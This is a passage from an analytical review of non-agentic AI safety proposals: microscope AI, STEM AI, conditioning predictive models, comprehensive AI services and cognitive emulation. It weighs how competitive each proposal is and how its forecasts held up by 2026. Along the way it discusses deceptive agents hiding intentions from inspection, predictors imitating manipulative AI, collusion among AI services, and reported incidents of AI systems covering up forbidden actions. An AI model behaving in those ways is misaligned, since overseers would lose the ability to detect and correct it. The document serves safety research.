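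On training competitiveness, Hubinger thought the success of predictors such as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, made it likely that developers could afford to train powerful ones. He was less sure about the cost of extracting their knowledge, which would depend on how good the tools became. He called performance "perhaps the biggest question mark", because microscope AI cannot act. It would not help with fine motor control, or with small decisions too numerous for people to make. But it might be enough if people mainly want advanced AI for a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive or an AI researcher. Keeping a person involved would then be fairly cheap, and customers might even pay more for it, because people find it easier to negotiate with a human.

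The amount of human work depends heavily on the number of decisions, as some invented figures illustrate. If specialists spend 200 hours using the tools to prepare one strategic decision, ten decisions take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. If a bank's staff spend one minute approving or refusing each of ten million card payments, they need about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people for a year. The bank could avoid most of this work by putting what its staff had learned into an ordinary program. Hubinger mentioned a similar possibility, that microscope AI could teach people how to build other systems safely. But this works only if people can understand the knowledge well enough to use it.

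### STEM AI

Developers would train STEM AI only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it isn't considering anything else. The aim is to keep it from learning how people think, because a system that knows little about people should be much worse at deceiving them. But Hubinger pointed out that a system considering only technical problems might still design another AI that considers people.

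STEM AI's training competitiveness depends on how hard science is for machine learning compared with subjects such as language. Hubinger cited progress on proving theorems and predicting the shapes of proteins, but didn't know how far that progress would go. He thought performance could again be a problem, because so much work lies outside science. Even so, new medicines or manufacturing methods might be worth more than anything other kinds of AI could provide. If people want advanced AI for those benefits, STEM AI might be enough. Its owners might also gain such an advantage that they could take their time making more general systems safe.

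STEM AI cannot work on alignment, since that would require it to think about people. Hubinger considered this a serious weakness, which no other proposal on his list shared. STEM AI might provide the technology for building more powerful AI without making that AI any safer. Developers could direct it towards projects that might help with alignment, such as simulating a human brain, but Hubinger was unsure whether this would work.

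### An agent from the same list

In one agentic proposal, developers train an agent by reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation with other agents and acceptance of correction. They inspect it with interpretability tools before releasing it. Hubinger expected training to be a problem, because collecting experience in a complicated environment can take far more resources than learning to predict text. He added that this would not matter if text prediction proved too weak to produce powerful AI. Performance would depend on whether developers could design an environment that teaches everything they want the agent to do.

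The agent does not clearly beat the non-agentic designs on competitiveness, because it might cost too much to train or fail to learn some of its tasks. Better training could fix those faults, but microscope AI could not run a warehouse however well it was trained. The agent also carries a safety risk that microscope AI is meant to avoid. Hubinger thought inspection after training was unlikely to catch an agent that was actively hiding its intentions.

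### Asking a predictor for a person's work

Three years later Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, returned to non-agentic designs with *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which proposed using a language model purely as a predictor. The prompt serves as evidence that some text exists, and the model produces what would probably come next in a world that contains it. Conditioning means choosing the prompt so that the probable continuation is useful.

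Researchers gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, much as a real article with that title might. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on alignment, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. Describing a better source had led the model to attempt a solution, but it had not solved alignment, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was its best attempt.

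Users might ask a more powerful model for the research that a group of scientists would publish after working on a problem for several years. But the model may assign a higher probability to an AI author than to a human one. If it then predicts what a superintelligent AI with harmful aims would write, its output could manipulate its readers.

This limits how much users can safely ask for, because a request becomes more dangerous as people become less likely to produce the requested work. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that such an AI already exists, and assumes that this AI could fake any document. If people would produce the requested document with a probability of 1 in 100, a human author is about 100 times as likely as the AI. At 1 in 10,000, the two are about equally likely, and at 1 in a million, the AI is about 100 times as likely as a human author.

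Hubinger and colleagues considered prompts that describe worlds where powerful AI is less likely, for example because a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories. They also suggested splitting the research into many short projects and running them separately. Users could not safely feed the results of one project into the next, because a year's research appearing overnight would itself be a sign that an AI had written it. These precautions make the predictor less competitive, since much research has to be done in sequence.

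The researchers still expected the approach to be competitive for a while. The best models of 2023 already seemed to be predictors, and developers spent most of their computation training them to predict. If further training with human feedback only selects which kind of text the model predicts, which the researchers thought possible, careful conditioning would be a variation on what developers already did. If that training instead turned the model into something other than a predictor, developers would have to stop or change it, and the safety argument would no longer apply.

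They also answered the argument, made by Gwern among others, that agents perform better. People can plan, so a model that predicts people can produce plans. It can also manage its own attention and computation while predicting. They saw a more serious problem when a model writes out its reasoning step by step. The best way for an AI to divide up a task may differ from a person's, so a model that imitates people may use its abilities badly.

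They expected the approach to stop working at a level they called "max human", which is roughly what any group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in about five years. Only an AI could plausibly have written work beyond that level. They hoped work below this limit would be enough to help align the next, more powerful models. They accepted that the method would not scale indefinitely, so it is a stopgap by the standard Leike and colleagues had set.

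The precautions were also easy for rivals to ignore. Training a large predictor is expensive, but anyone who has one can type a reckless prompt. The careful group would therefore have to use its predictor to make the world safer before less careful groups had equally good models.

### What became of the ideas

Microscope AI needed tools that could reveal nearly everything important inside a network. In 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared this goal to an extremely precise MRI scan and wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. But that December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to more immediate safety problems on which they could measure their progress.

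Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that over the past year the team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was a concern that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what they write. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

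Interpretability research therefore continues, but now mostly to check on agents. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a tool that identifies concepts a model represents partway through its computation. This resembles microscope AI, but it shows what a model is working on, whereas people would use microscope AI to learn about subjects such as kidneys or proteins. Even researchers who still want to reverse-engineer networks mostly have aims other than microscope AI. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists the purposes of such work as predicting a model's behaviour, auditing it and changing its goals safely.

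It is also unclear how far people can trust what the tools show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper cites research showing that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings. This is a serious problem for microscope AI, because an untrained network has learned nothing about the world. People would have to test each discovery independently before relying on it, as the doctors in the kidney example would.

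Some researchers think the retreat is premature. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends full understanding as a goal, arguing that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of how parts of networks work. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters, discusses results from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that people may need to examine far fewer parts than feared, though they would still have to turn those parts into useful knowledge.

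AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was a partial success for STEM AI. Biologists around the world use it, which shows that a purely scientific system can be extremely valuable. However, it does only one kind of task, while Hubinger had in mind a powerful problem-solver for science in general. Developers found they could build general problem-solvers by training models on huge amounts of human writing, and those models now do advanced mathematics and science. They also learn a great deal about people, which STEM AI was supposed to prevent.

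Developers also abandoned the main precaution in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which was to have models predict only people. Hubinger and colleagues considered it highly unsafe to ask models to predict AI systems. They acknowledged that a model predicting a human assistant will claim to be human. Companies instead train their models to behave as AI assistants. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists developing "the ideal persona" for its assistant Claude among the team's tasks. This training may still be a form of conditioning, but the character it selects is an AI. The growing amount of AI-written text online has also made it harder to train a model that expects every author to be human.

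### How well the grades predicted this

Hubinger was right to think that developers could afford to train powerful predictors and to doubt that people could easily extract what those predictors had learned. Microscope AI would not have been ready by 2026 even if every leading developer had agreed to use it, because interpretability tools were not good enough. Its lack of adoption is therefore poor evidence that agents outcompeted it. Two leading companies did build well-staffed interpretability teams, partly because developers can use the tools on agents too.

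For STEM AI, the training condition turned out to matter more than the performance condition. Scientific AI proved as valuable as Hubinger had hoped, but general models became good at science too, so developers had little commercial reason to keep their models from learning about people. An agreement among developers could still give them a reason, but they would have to give up the general models' other uses.

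Designs that Hubinger rated favourably were not always adopted either. He saw a strong theoretical case for the performance of debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a human judge, yet debate has remained mainly a research topic. Leading developers combined large predictors with reinforcement learning, human feedback and some interpretability, a mixture that matches none of his eleven proposals exactly. His conditions helped identify where each design might fail, but a researcher in 2020 could not have used them to predict which designs developers would use.

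## Comprehensive AI services: many bounded systems instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that a large collection of limited AI systems could do anything a general agent could do, so nobody would have a good reason to build the agent. He called the collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Supporters of oracles, microscope AI and STEM AI, by contrast, mostly accept that an agent could do more, and argue that people can accept less capable systems.

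A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Drexler's services are bounded, meaning that each works on a defined task with limited time and resources and then stops. Translation was one of his main examples. An excellent translation system might need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, but its job ends with the last sentence of the text, so acquiring more computers or preventing a shutdown would only waste effort.

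Some services would be agents. Drexler expected people to want systems that plan and act, such as self-driving cars, and he had no objection as long as their tasks were bounded. He wanted to avoid a single system that can do everything, pursues open-ended goals and rewrites itself, which he called an AGI agent. CAIS is therefore non-agentic only in the sense that the collection as a whole has no goal of its own.

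### Services that build services

CAIS is comprehensive because one of its services is developing new services. This lets it handle unforeseen tasks that a fixed set of services could not. If a client needs something that no existing system can do, the development services determine what the client wants, then design, train and test a system to do it.

Drexler thought this ability would grow out of ordinary research. Developing AI consists of tasks such as choosing a network's design, preparing data and running tests. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these too, and each improvement speeds up the next. By 2017, researchers were already using machine learning to search for better network designs. The technology as a whole could therefore improve very fast without any single system redesigning itself. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) noted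 a parallel with Drexler's views on nanotechnology, where he favoured precise manufacturing over machines that copy themselves.

Developers would also separate building a system from using it. They would test each version before release, and it would then stay fixed until they replaced it. Released versions would not contain the machinery for making new AI systems.

Suppose a town wants a footbridge over a river and uses Drexler's scheme for engineering design. A conversation service asks the councillors what they want. They settle the budget and the route, and require wheelchair access. A second service turns these wishes into exact requirements, such as a maximum slope. Another proposes hundreds of designs, and a simulator tests each one in high winds and under a crowd. Separate services look for faults and predict what residents would dislike. If no existing service can predict how floods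 would erode the riverbed around the supports, a development service builds one. The councillors then choose from a handful of designs, after seeing the costs and risks of each.

A single agent would need all the same abilities to design the bridge. Dividing them among separate services lets people test the flood service on its own, control what information it receives and compare its results with a competing service's, even if they don't understand the network inside it.

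Drexler applied the same approach to a problem from Soares, who had imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. Such a system might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that developers would be unlikely to treat all cancer research as one task for one system. Modelling cells, running experiments, deciding what to fund and treating patients are different jobs, and the law already requires people to oversee several of them.

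### The argument that an agent adds nothing

Drexler's case against building a general agent can be put in six steps:

1. People value AI for the tasks it performs.
2. Services, including the service of building new ones, could together perform any task that a general agent could.
3. A general agent would need the same abilities inside it, so packing them into one system makes nothing simpler.
4. Developers can reach comprehensive services gradually with familiar methods, while a self-improving agent needs conceptual breakthroughs.
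5. Services are easier to test and to check against each other.
6. So there is no compelling practical reason to build the agent.

If this is right, CAIS has no alignment tax, because it would match an agent's performance and be ready sooner. Developers would then choose it without any agreement to do so, and the competitiveness premise would count in its favour.

The second step is nearly true by definition. Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and that anyone who thinks an agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible. But a collection of services that can do every task may still do some of them slowly or badly, so users might still prefer a single agent.

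Competitiveness therefore depends mainly on the third and fourth steps. The third is weaker than it looks, because two systems can need the same abilities but different amounts of training and communication. A single system can use what it has learned about chemistry in every task, while separate services must each learn it or keep passing it to each other. The fourth was a forecast about machine learning, and in 2019 it was unclear whether it would prove correct.

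Drexler also had to explain why human oversight wouldn't slow the services down. In basic AI research, he argued, people can set objectives and watch for danger from outside the process, without approving each step. In applications such as the footbridge, finding out what people want is part of the task. He conceded that AI would take over decisions where speed is critical, including missile guidance and Gwern's example of financial trading. But he argued that strategic decisions allow more time, and that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

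Drexler also rightly points out that AI systems need less human supervision when they share what they learn. Suppose that delivery robots will meet 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and that a person needs ten minutes to advise on each. A single robot learning alone would need about 1,700 hours of help. If 10,000 robots share what they learn, the same advice averages ten minutes per robot. However, copies of a general agent could pool their experience just as well, so this doesn't give services an advantage.

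Drexler still expected that somebody would probably build AGI agents "unless actively prevented", because many people have long dreamed of doing so. Advanced services would make such agents easier to build. He also saw no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. He hoped people would first use the services to build strong defences, though this would still need a good deal of coordination.

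### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, agreed that services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

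His own article illustrated the difficulty of combining services. While writing it, he had to keep in mind a general impression of Drexler's ideas, which he kept revising. If one service understood the ideas and another wrote the text, it is unclear what the first should pass to the second. A summary would leave things out, and a service that could do both jobs would be well on the way to general intelligence.

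Ngo objected to requiring that people specify an AI system's parts, or at least understand what each one does, because machine learning had repeatedly done better when systems found their own internal structure. He did not object to separate parts themselves, which a brain has too. He also expected that many services would need similar abilities, so merging them would be cheaper. If the merged system could pick up new tasks as quickly as a person does, nobody would need to train a new service for each task, and the result would be the kind of AGI that safety researchers already worried about.

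Another problem is that something has to choose and combine the services. For a long and unfamiliar project, whatever does this would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out plans over months. Ngo doubted that developers could keep it as narrowly bounded as a translation service. He also expected companies to remove people to be more efficient. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, a company may drop the executive and tell the system to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

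Shah, who summarised the report for other safety researchers, also expected unified systems to outperform services eventually. He thought services would come first because they need less computation, but that systems trained as a whole would then overtake them, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. About two years later, he refined this prediction, saying that a unified system does better on any given task once it has enough data and computation, and that harder tasks need more. He therefore expected combinations of systems to do the most complex work at any given time, while unified systems steadily took over what the combinations used to do.

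Drexler had answered some of this in the report. He thought that many kinds of knowledge barely interact, so merging the daily work of organic chemistry and customer relations would gain little. He also argued that separate components can make a system more reliable. A driving system trained only on roads may rarely see a child chase a ball, while a component trained to predict people's behaviour in many settings will have learned about this from playgrounds. Shah accepted that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations. But Drexler didn't account for a general model trained on huge amounts of varied data, which also learns about playgrounds.

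### Agents assembled from services

A reader of Shah's summary asked why nobody would connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and give the pair internet access. Shah replied that the pair would differ from the AGI agent Drexler had in mind, because nobody would have trained it as a whole to pursue a long-term goal. When the reader pressed the point, Shah conceded that a plan could still contain harmful steps, such as deceiving people who might interfere. People could catch such steps by reading the plan first, but a developer in a hurry could skip that check.

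The objection turned out to be a good one. AutoGPT was roughly this arrangement, and although it was unreliable, its makers needed no conceptual breakthrough to build it.

The same reader pointed out that seizing power before others had prepared defences could be a compelling reason for somebody to build an agent first. Drexler's argument about value works best for ordinary customers, who want a task done and don't care what kind of system does it. For defence against people who want power, he relied on advanced services arriving well before agents, so that governments could use them to rehearse attacks, monitor dangerous activity and build up far more resources than any attacker. If agents are easy to assemble from services, governments may have little time for these preparations.

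Soares put the safety half of Ngo's dilemma more strongly. He expected that dividing AI into services would either miss "the heart of intelligence", leaving the services too weak to matter, or put enough general intelligence into one service to bring back the whole alignment problem. On this view, dividing AI into more services doesn't help, because a system powerful enough to matter would still need the dangerous ability in at least one of them.

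Drexler's report allows for superintelligent services and relies on the relations between them for safety. If several systems have different training, information and tasks, one can check another's work, and a plot fails if any of them exposes it. Drexler later compared this to human conspiracies, which become harder to hold together as more potential defectors join. This is a reasonable answer to Soares if the systems really are different, but not if they are copies of the same model or if one is so capable that the others can't judge its work.

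### The open agency model

Drexler returned to the proposal in 2023, after language models had changed the field, and argued for "open agencies". In these, people guide the work and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems, with no single opaque agent in charge. For example, a health ministry preparing for an epidemic might ask several models for plans and have others criticise them. Officials would choose a plan, and other systems would carry out parts of it and report back. The arrangement is meant to tolerate some faults, so that safety doesn't depend on every component being perfectly aligned.

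The biggest change from 2019 is that specialisation can come from the role a model is given. Drexler observed that language models can readily play diverse roles, and proposed "role architectures", in which the same kind of model might serve as planner, critic or adviser. This largely answers Ngo's point about shared abilities, because each role can draw on everything the model knows. But it weakens the checks. If the planner and the critic are the same model with different instructions, they may overlook the same mistakes, and a bad aim that training failed to remove from one will probably be in the other.

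Another researcher, who was working on a related open agency architecture, accepted much of Soares's description. He agreed that the general intelligence would be in one component, which people would control by checking its plans against formal specifications. He was willing to bypass the central problem if that produced a system people could trust for a limited period, though not one they could defer to forever. Byrnes had seen a similar temporary role for oracles.

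### The forecast and the AI of 2026

Drexler was wrong about how developers would specialise their systems. He found it implausible that training a single system was the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, and had difficulty imagining what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after his report. By 2026, people were using the same few general models for programming, mathematics, legal questions and much else. These models also translate, which was his example of a separate service. Self-driving cars, however, still mostly run on separate systems.

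He had some reason to expect specialisation. He cited a 2017 translation network in which small sub-networks, called experts, had learned by themselves to handle different aspects of language. Many large language models now have a similar structure, but their experts rarely divide the work into tasks people would recognise, so nobody can inspect them as separate services. This is closer to what Ngo expected.

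The division of labour has returned in another form, with companies running general models in large teams. In June 2025 Anthropic described an early example, a research tool in which a lead agent planned the work and assigned parts of it to several subagents that searched at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test, the team did about 90% better than a single agent. It also used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent, so the team cost nearly four times as much to run. Anthropic also met in practice the difficulty Ngo described with splitting up an article. It said teams were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context, which included most programming at the time.

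Since then, teams have grown larger and have also taken on long programming projects. Drexler deserves some credit for this, because dividing a large task among systems with limited roles has proved useful even when each system could do any of the jobs. The pattern also fits Shah's refined prediction well, since teams do the hardest work and a single new model often takes over tasks that needed a team a year earlier.

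However, these teams are not comprehensive AI services, because each team as a whole is an agent even though its subagents have bounded tasks. In Drexler's model, people set the goals and the collection of services as a whole pursues none. In a typical team, a lead agent receives a goal, decides how to divide it and keeps working until the team has reached it. This lead agent is the overseer Ngo worried about. It usually runs on the same model as its subagents or a closely related one, so the team lacks the diversity that Drexler relied on to prevent collusion.

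Drexler's account of AI research has held up better. AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research, and each generation helps to build the next. No single machine has rapidly become more capable by rewriting itself in isolation. Developers still release fixed versions of their models, as he described, though agents can now keep notes between tasks and carry over some of what they learn. People also still make the main strategic decisions in companies and governments, but this is weaker evidence, because executives can still add something to AI advice.

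### Forecast or research agenda

From the start, the main criticism of CAIS was that unified agents would outcompete services. But even Ngo, who made this objection most clearly, thought CAIS was more valuable as a research agenda than as a prediction. He wanted more work on the properties of AI systems made of bounded parts, including whether they would be safer.

He still thought technical researchers should concentrate on agents, though he was less sure of this than of his other claims. He considered agents more dangerous, so a smaller proportional cut in their risk could do more good. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes four and a half. His argument rests partly on competitiveness, because he expected agents to overtake services eventually, and partly on the size of the risk. The calculation leaves out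 how many people already work on each problem.

CAIS also gave researchers less to build than most proposals do. Drexler meant it both as a description of where AI was going and as advice to keep going that way, and if developers are going to build services anyway, a safety researcher has little reason to spend years designing them. Drexler considered the fit with existing work an advantage, since developers more readily adopt safety measures that fit what they already do. The interim guidelines he suggested would mostly consist of existing good practice and place little burden on anyone.

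Drexler did leave some problems open, including when a combination of services might start to behave like a dangerous agent and how to train models that predict what people would approve of. He also wanted research on agents to continue. These questions were scattered through a report of about 200 pages and forty loosely connected sections, with no prototype or benchmark to start from. Shah read it three or four times because he found it so hard to understand. Years later, *How and why to read Drexler on AI* still advised readers to partly reinvent Drexler's ideas, and listed when people would still want agents among the questions he had underexplored.

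Drexler blamed "unitary-agent social proof", meaning that researchers studied single agents because everyone around them did. He is not neutral, and Ngo and Shah had given substantive reasons for expecting agents to outcompete bounded systems. Still, they were disputing a forecast. Nobody in the exchange judged a known alignment tax too high, because Drexler had said there wasn't one and his critics had no measurements of its size.

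When general language models arrived, the forecast looked wrong, and interest in the research agenda fell. But the agenda's main question, when a group of limited systems begins to act as one agent, matters more now that companies run such groups every day. Researchers could also now measure the competitive disadvantage that Drexler denied. They could give the same projects to an ordinary team of AI systems and to a team in which the members run on different models and people set each goal.

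## Cognitive emulation: AI limited to human-like reasoning

Drexler hoped to make AI safer by limiting each system's task, while Conjecture, a London alignment company that Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded in 2022, wanted to limit how a system thinks. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building AI that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Strong chess programs search millions of positions or rely on a neural network that nobody can fully explain. A cognitive emulation would look for threats, recall familiar patterns and plan a few moves ahead, as a human player does.

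Conjecture wanted cognitive emulation to reproduce the steps of human thought, whether in ordinary code or a neural network. The name can mislead, because Conjecture did not plan to scan a brain and simulate its neurons. It wanted systems that people could understand directly, whereas a simulated brain would be as hard to understand as the original, and people would trust it only because they trusted the copying.

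### Boundable systems

Conjecture's stated goal was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". It called a system boundable if its developers understand it well enough to know beforehand what it can't do, and its users can keep it within those limits. Large language models don't meet this standard, since people were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release.

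Developers usually make a model more capable by training a larger network on more data, without learning how the network works. Conjecture called such unexplained computation "Magic". It expected to need some, but wanted to track where it was and why. It compared this to Rust, a programming language in which programmers have to label any code that might handle memory unsafely. The label shows reviewers where to look, though it doesn't make the code safe. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) described systems that developers would assemble from components, using language models sparingly and training them for specific, predictable tasks.

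Cognitive emulations were to be limited to roughly human ability, because laws and institutions already deal with people. A bank that requires two employees to approve a large payment, for example, assumes that neither can imitate the other perfectly or send ten thousand convincing emails overnight. Under a test Conjecture proposed, cognitive emulations should be able to replace the people in any arrangement without changing much about how it works.

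One reader objected that people with ordinary human abilities run the companies racing to build dangerous AI, so existing institutions evidently don't control human-level intelligence very well. Conjecture itself cited that race as a reason for keeping its methods secret. But its claim was more modest than the objection implies. The company held only that society has long experience of the conditions in which people behave acceptably, not that people are inherently safe.

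### A program that comes with its reasons

In a 2023 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, Leahy, then Conjecture's chief executive, gave an example of what a finished system might do. Somebody who can't program asks for a program. GPT-4 will write one and explain it if asked, but the explanation may have nothing to do with how the model produced the code, and a second request may bring a different explanation. A cognitive emulation system would return the program with a trace, a record of the evidence and reasoning behind each decision. The user could select any step, ask why the system took it, and keep asking until the answer was a fact or a simple piece of logic.

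Conjecture published no design, so this more detailed example is partly guesswork. A clinic manager wants a program to remind patients when their yearly blood test is overdue. The system first writes down what "overdue" means and where it will find the date of each patient's last test. It then splits the job into reading the records, comparing dates, wording the message and sending it. Ordinary code does everything except the wording, which goes to a small language model that can only return a short text. The system labels that step in its trace as one nobody can fully explain.

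The manager reads the trace and notices that the system takes each patient's last test from the clinic's records. Some patients have their blood tested at the hospital, so the program would contact them unnecessarily. The manager corrects the step, runs the program on ten old cases and decides to use it. An ordinary language model could have made the same mistake, but a manager who can't read code would have found it only when patients complained.

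But checking takes time. If a larger program has a trace of 400 steps and each takes half a minute to read, reading them all takes 200 minutes, while checking 20 at random takes ten. If 40 of the steps are wrong, the sample will include at least one of them almost nine times in ten. If only one is wrong, the sample will include it one time in twenty. Spot checks will therefore usually expose a system that makes many errors, but they are likely to miss a single hidden flaw, which is what safety researchers worry about most.

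Leahy cited his own computer as evidence that such traces are possible. Nobody understands all of it, but engineers somewhere can explain each part, because thousands of people had to explain their work to one another to build it. Spencer Greenberg, who was interviewing him, pointed out that scientists often follow a hunch they can't explain and only afterwards find arguments that convince others. Leahy largely agreed, and thought it might take 50 years of research to reproduce human intuition cleanly, though language models could supply it in the meantime. But he thought people overrate flashes of genius, since most science and engineering happens on paper and between people, who can pass on only what they can put into words.

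This is a good argument that people can check finished work step by step, but a weaker one about where the work comes from. If a language model supplies the hunches, the trace can record that a hunch occurred and how somebody tested it, but not why the model produced it.

Conjecture accepted large losses of ability in exchange for this understanding. Its systems would still have some advantages over people, such as never needing sleep, but Leahy said they could not invent any technology that the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann couldn't have invented. A system that chose chess moves through human-like reasoning would lose to a free phone app. The systems would also be less general, because somebody would have to work out how people do each new kind of task before a system could do it the same way, while a general model can simply attempt it.

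### Is it an agent?

Cognitive emulation is intended to be a non-agentic design. Leahy said that the systems he was describing "are not agents". They would supply reasoning, and a person would decide what to use it for. Conjecture also ruled out autonomous agents in its July introduction and wanted a human in the loop.

Cognitive emulation mainly restricts how a system thinks, and a system that thinks like a person can act like one. To pass Conjecture's replacement test, an emulation would have to be able to do the job of an employee who spends three months opening a new branch, which involves pursuing a goal over many steps. Leahy warned that someone could put a loop around the system, as AutoGPT did with GPT-4, and tell it to build nanotechnology. The system would then be an agent, and nobody could rely on its limits any more. He expected that breaking the safety guarantees would often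 make such a system stronger, which gives impatient users a reason to break them.

A rule permitting only cognitive emulations would also be harder to enforce than Byrnes's rule for oracles. To confirm that a system reasons only in human ways, an inspector would need to understand how it works and have the developer's full cooperation.

Limiting each system to human ability doesn't limit what many of them can do together. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 years of one person's work in a year. Leahy wanted the technology to let one person work like about a thousand human-level AIs, but in the same interview he said that a thousand sociopaths as clever as von Neumann could probably destroy the world, or at least start a world war. If he was right, the human-level limit provides only part of the safety. The rest depends on the systems having no goals of their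 own and on their users, whom the design does not restrain. Leahy acknowledged that a cognitive emulation asked to shoot its user in the foot would take off the whole leg, whereas an aligned system would refuse.

### Competing with ordinary models

Conjecture called its approach "a slower path" to AGI and compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue needed extensive specialised human work and was still far weaker than AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself. With this comparison, Conjecture came close to conceding a large alignment tax in both training and performance. One reader asked Conjecture whether it expected its systems to match ordinary deep learning, whether customers would prefer them and, if not, whether the plan depended on lawmakers banning everything else.

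Conjecture offered customers reliability. A business could read how a system reached its answer, correct mistakes and change the method, instead of rewording a question and hoping for a better answer. This could be worth paying for in insurance or medicine, where staff have to justify their decisions. It is worth less to a company that mainly wants work done quickly, and general models were also becoming more reliable every year.

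Other readers pointed out that researchers had tried something similar for decades, writing down experts' reasoning as explicit rules. The resulting programs fell far behind networks that learned from data. Cognitive emulation has a better chance because a language model can handle the parts of a task that nobody can put into rules. But giving the language model more of the work, which is likely to improve performance, also makes it harder to be sure of the system's limits.

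One critic thought the project might have been worthwhile if Conjecture had announced it seven years earlier, but that in 2023 it was too late to catch up. Someone replied that a private company began sequencing the human genome years after the public project and finished at about the same time. But that company had a faster method, and Conjecture had chosen a slower one.

Conjecture hoped to use its systems to speed up alignment research and so end the period of greatest danger "before the first AGI is deployed". Poor performance might be tolerable for internal research of this kind, as Leike argued, but the systems still have to be ready in time. If rivals are five years from AGI and a useful cognitive emulation is eight years away, someone has to delay the rivals by three years, however good the emulation turns out to be.

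Leahy's answer was that governments should intervene. He told Clearer Thinking that a few powerful people were racing towards something that would predictably harm the public and could not agree among themselves to stop, and that governments exist to solve this kind of problem. He thought that slowing AI down was possible and very important, and already spent much of his time talking to policymakers and journalists. He had also suggested elsewhere that year that Conjecture could use its systems to produce enormous wealth and trade it for promises not to build AGI. That might work for a company that already had the best system, but it doesn't explain how a company on a slower path would build the best system first.

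Competitors might also copy the capability and leave out the limits. Leahy agreed that this would be disastrous. He said careful people could do useful work with an early version, which he compared to a machine with a 200-page safety manual, but that it would kill everyone if it leaked to careless people. He wanted security good enough to keep out hostile governments, and he urged all AI researchers to stop publishing.

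Even if security prevented theft, other companies would have tried to reproduce a new architecture if Conjecture had shown that it worked, and they might not have cared about the traces. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a system is safe, so they would have had to take Conjecture's word for it, much as they have to with companies that build ordinary models.

### Working alone and in secret

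Conjecture said in February 2023 that it would share few technical details about cognitive emulation because other companies were racing. Several readers liked the general idea but couldn't tell what anyone would do next. One said it sounded more like a wish than a research agenda. Another guessed that it meant a lot of interpretability research and asked which papers a study group should read.

Secrecy made sense if Leahy was right that the design would be dangerous in careless hands. But it also kept outside researchers from finding mistakes, building on the work or estimating how much performance the design gave up. A government considering whether to require such systems would have had the same difficulty evaluating them. Conjecture needed governments to restrain its rivals, yet it withheld evidence that might have persuaded them a safer alternative was available. Its secrecy did not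 strictly contradict its need for regulation, because governments could still have banned the most dangerous systems without knowing anything about Conjecture's.

Another criticism was that a small laboratory does the most good by making things that others can add to their own systems. Anyone with a neural network could use Conjecture's earlier interpretability research, but cognitive emulation had little connection to other laboratories' work. On this view, it would be useful only if Conjecture succeeded on an extraordinary scale.

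In an invented example, complete success has a value of 100 and a 2% chance, which gives the agenda an expected value of 2. A useful tool with a value of 5 and an even chance of adoption has an expected value of 2.5. Now suppose the agenda also has a 30% chance of producing a method with a value of 5 to other laboratories. Its expected value rises to 3.5 if Conjecture publishes the method and stays at 2 if it doesn't. Whatever the figures, secrecy removes the value the method would have for other laboratories.

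One reader defended the agenda by arguing that nobody knew how to solve alignment, so a very different approach was welcome even if it would probably fail. Few researchers choose projects that will achieve either a great deal or nothing, which makes such projects likely to be neglected. This is a reasonable defence of having one laboratory like Conjecture among many. The argument is stronger if a failed project leaves something others can use, which requires publication.

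### From cognitive emulation to cognitive software

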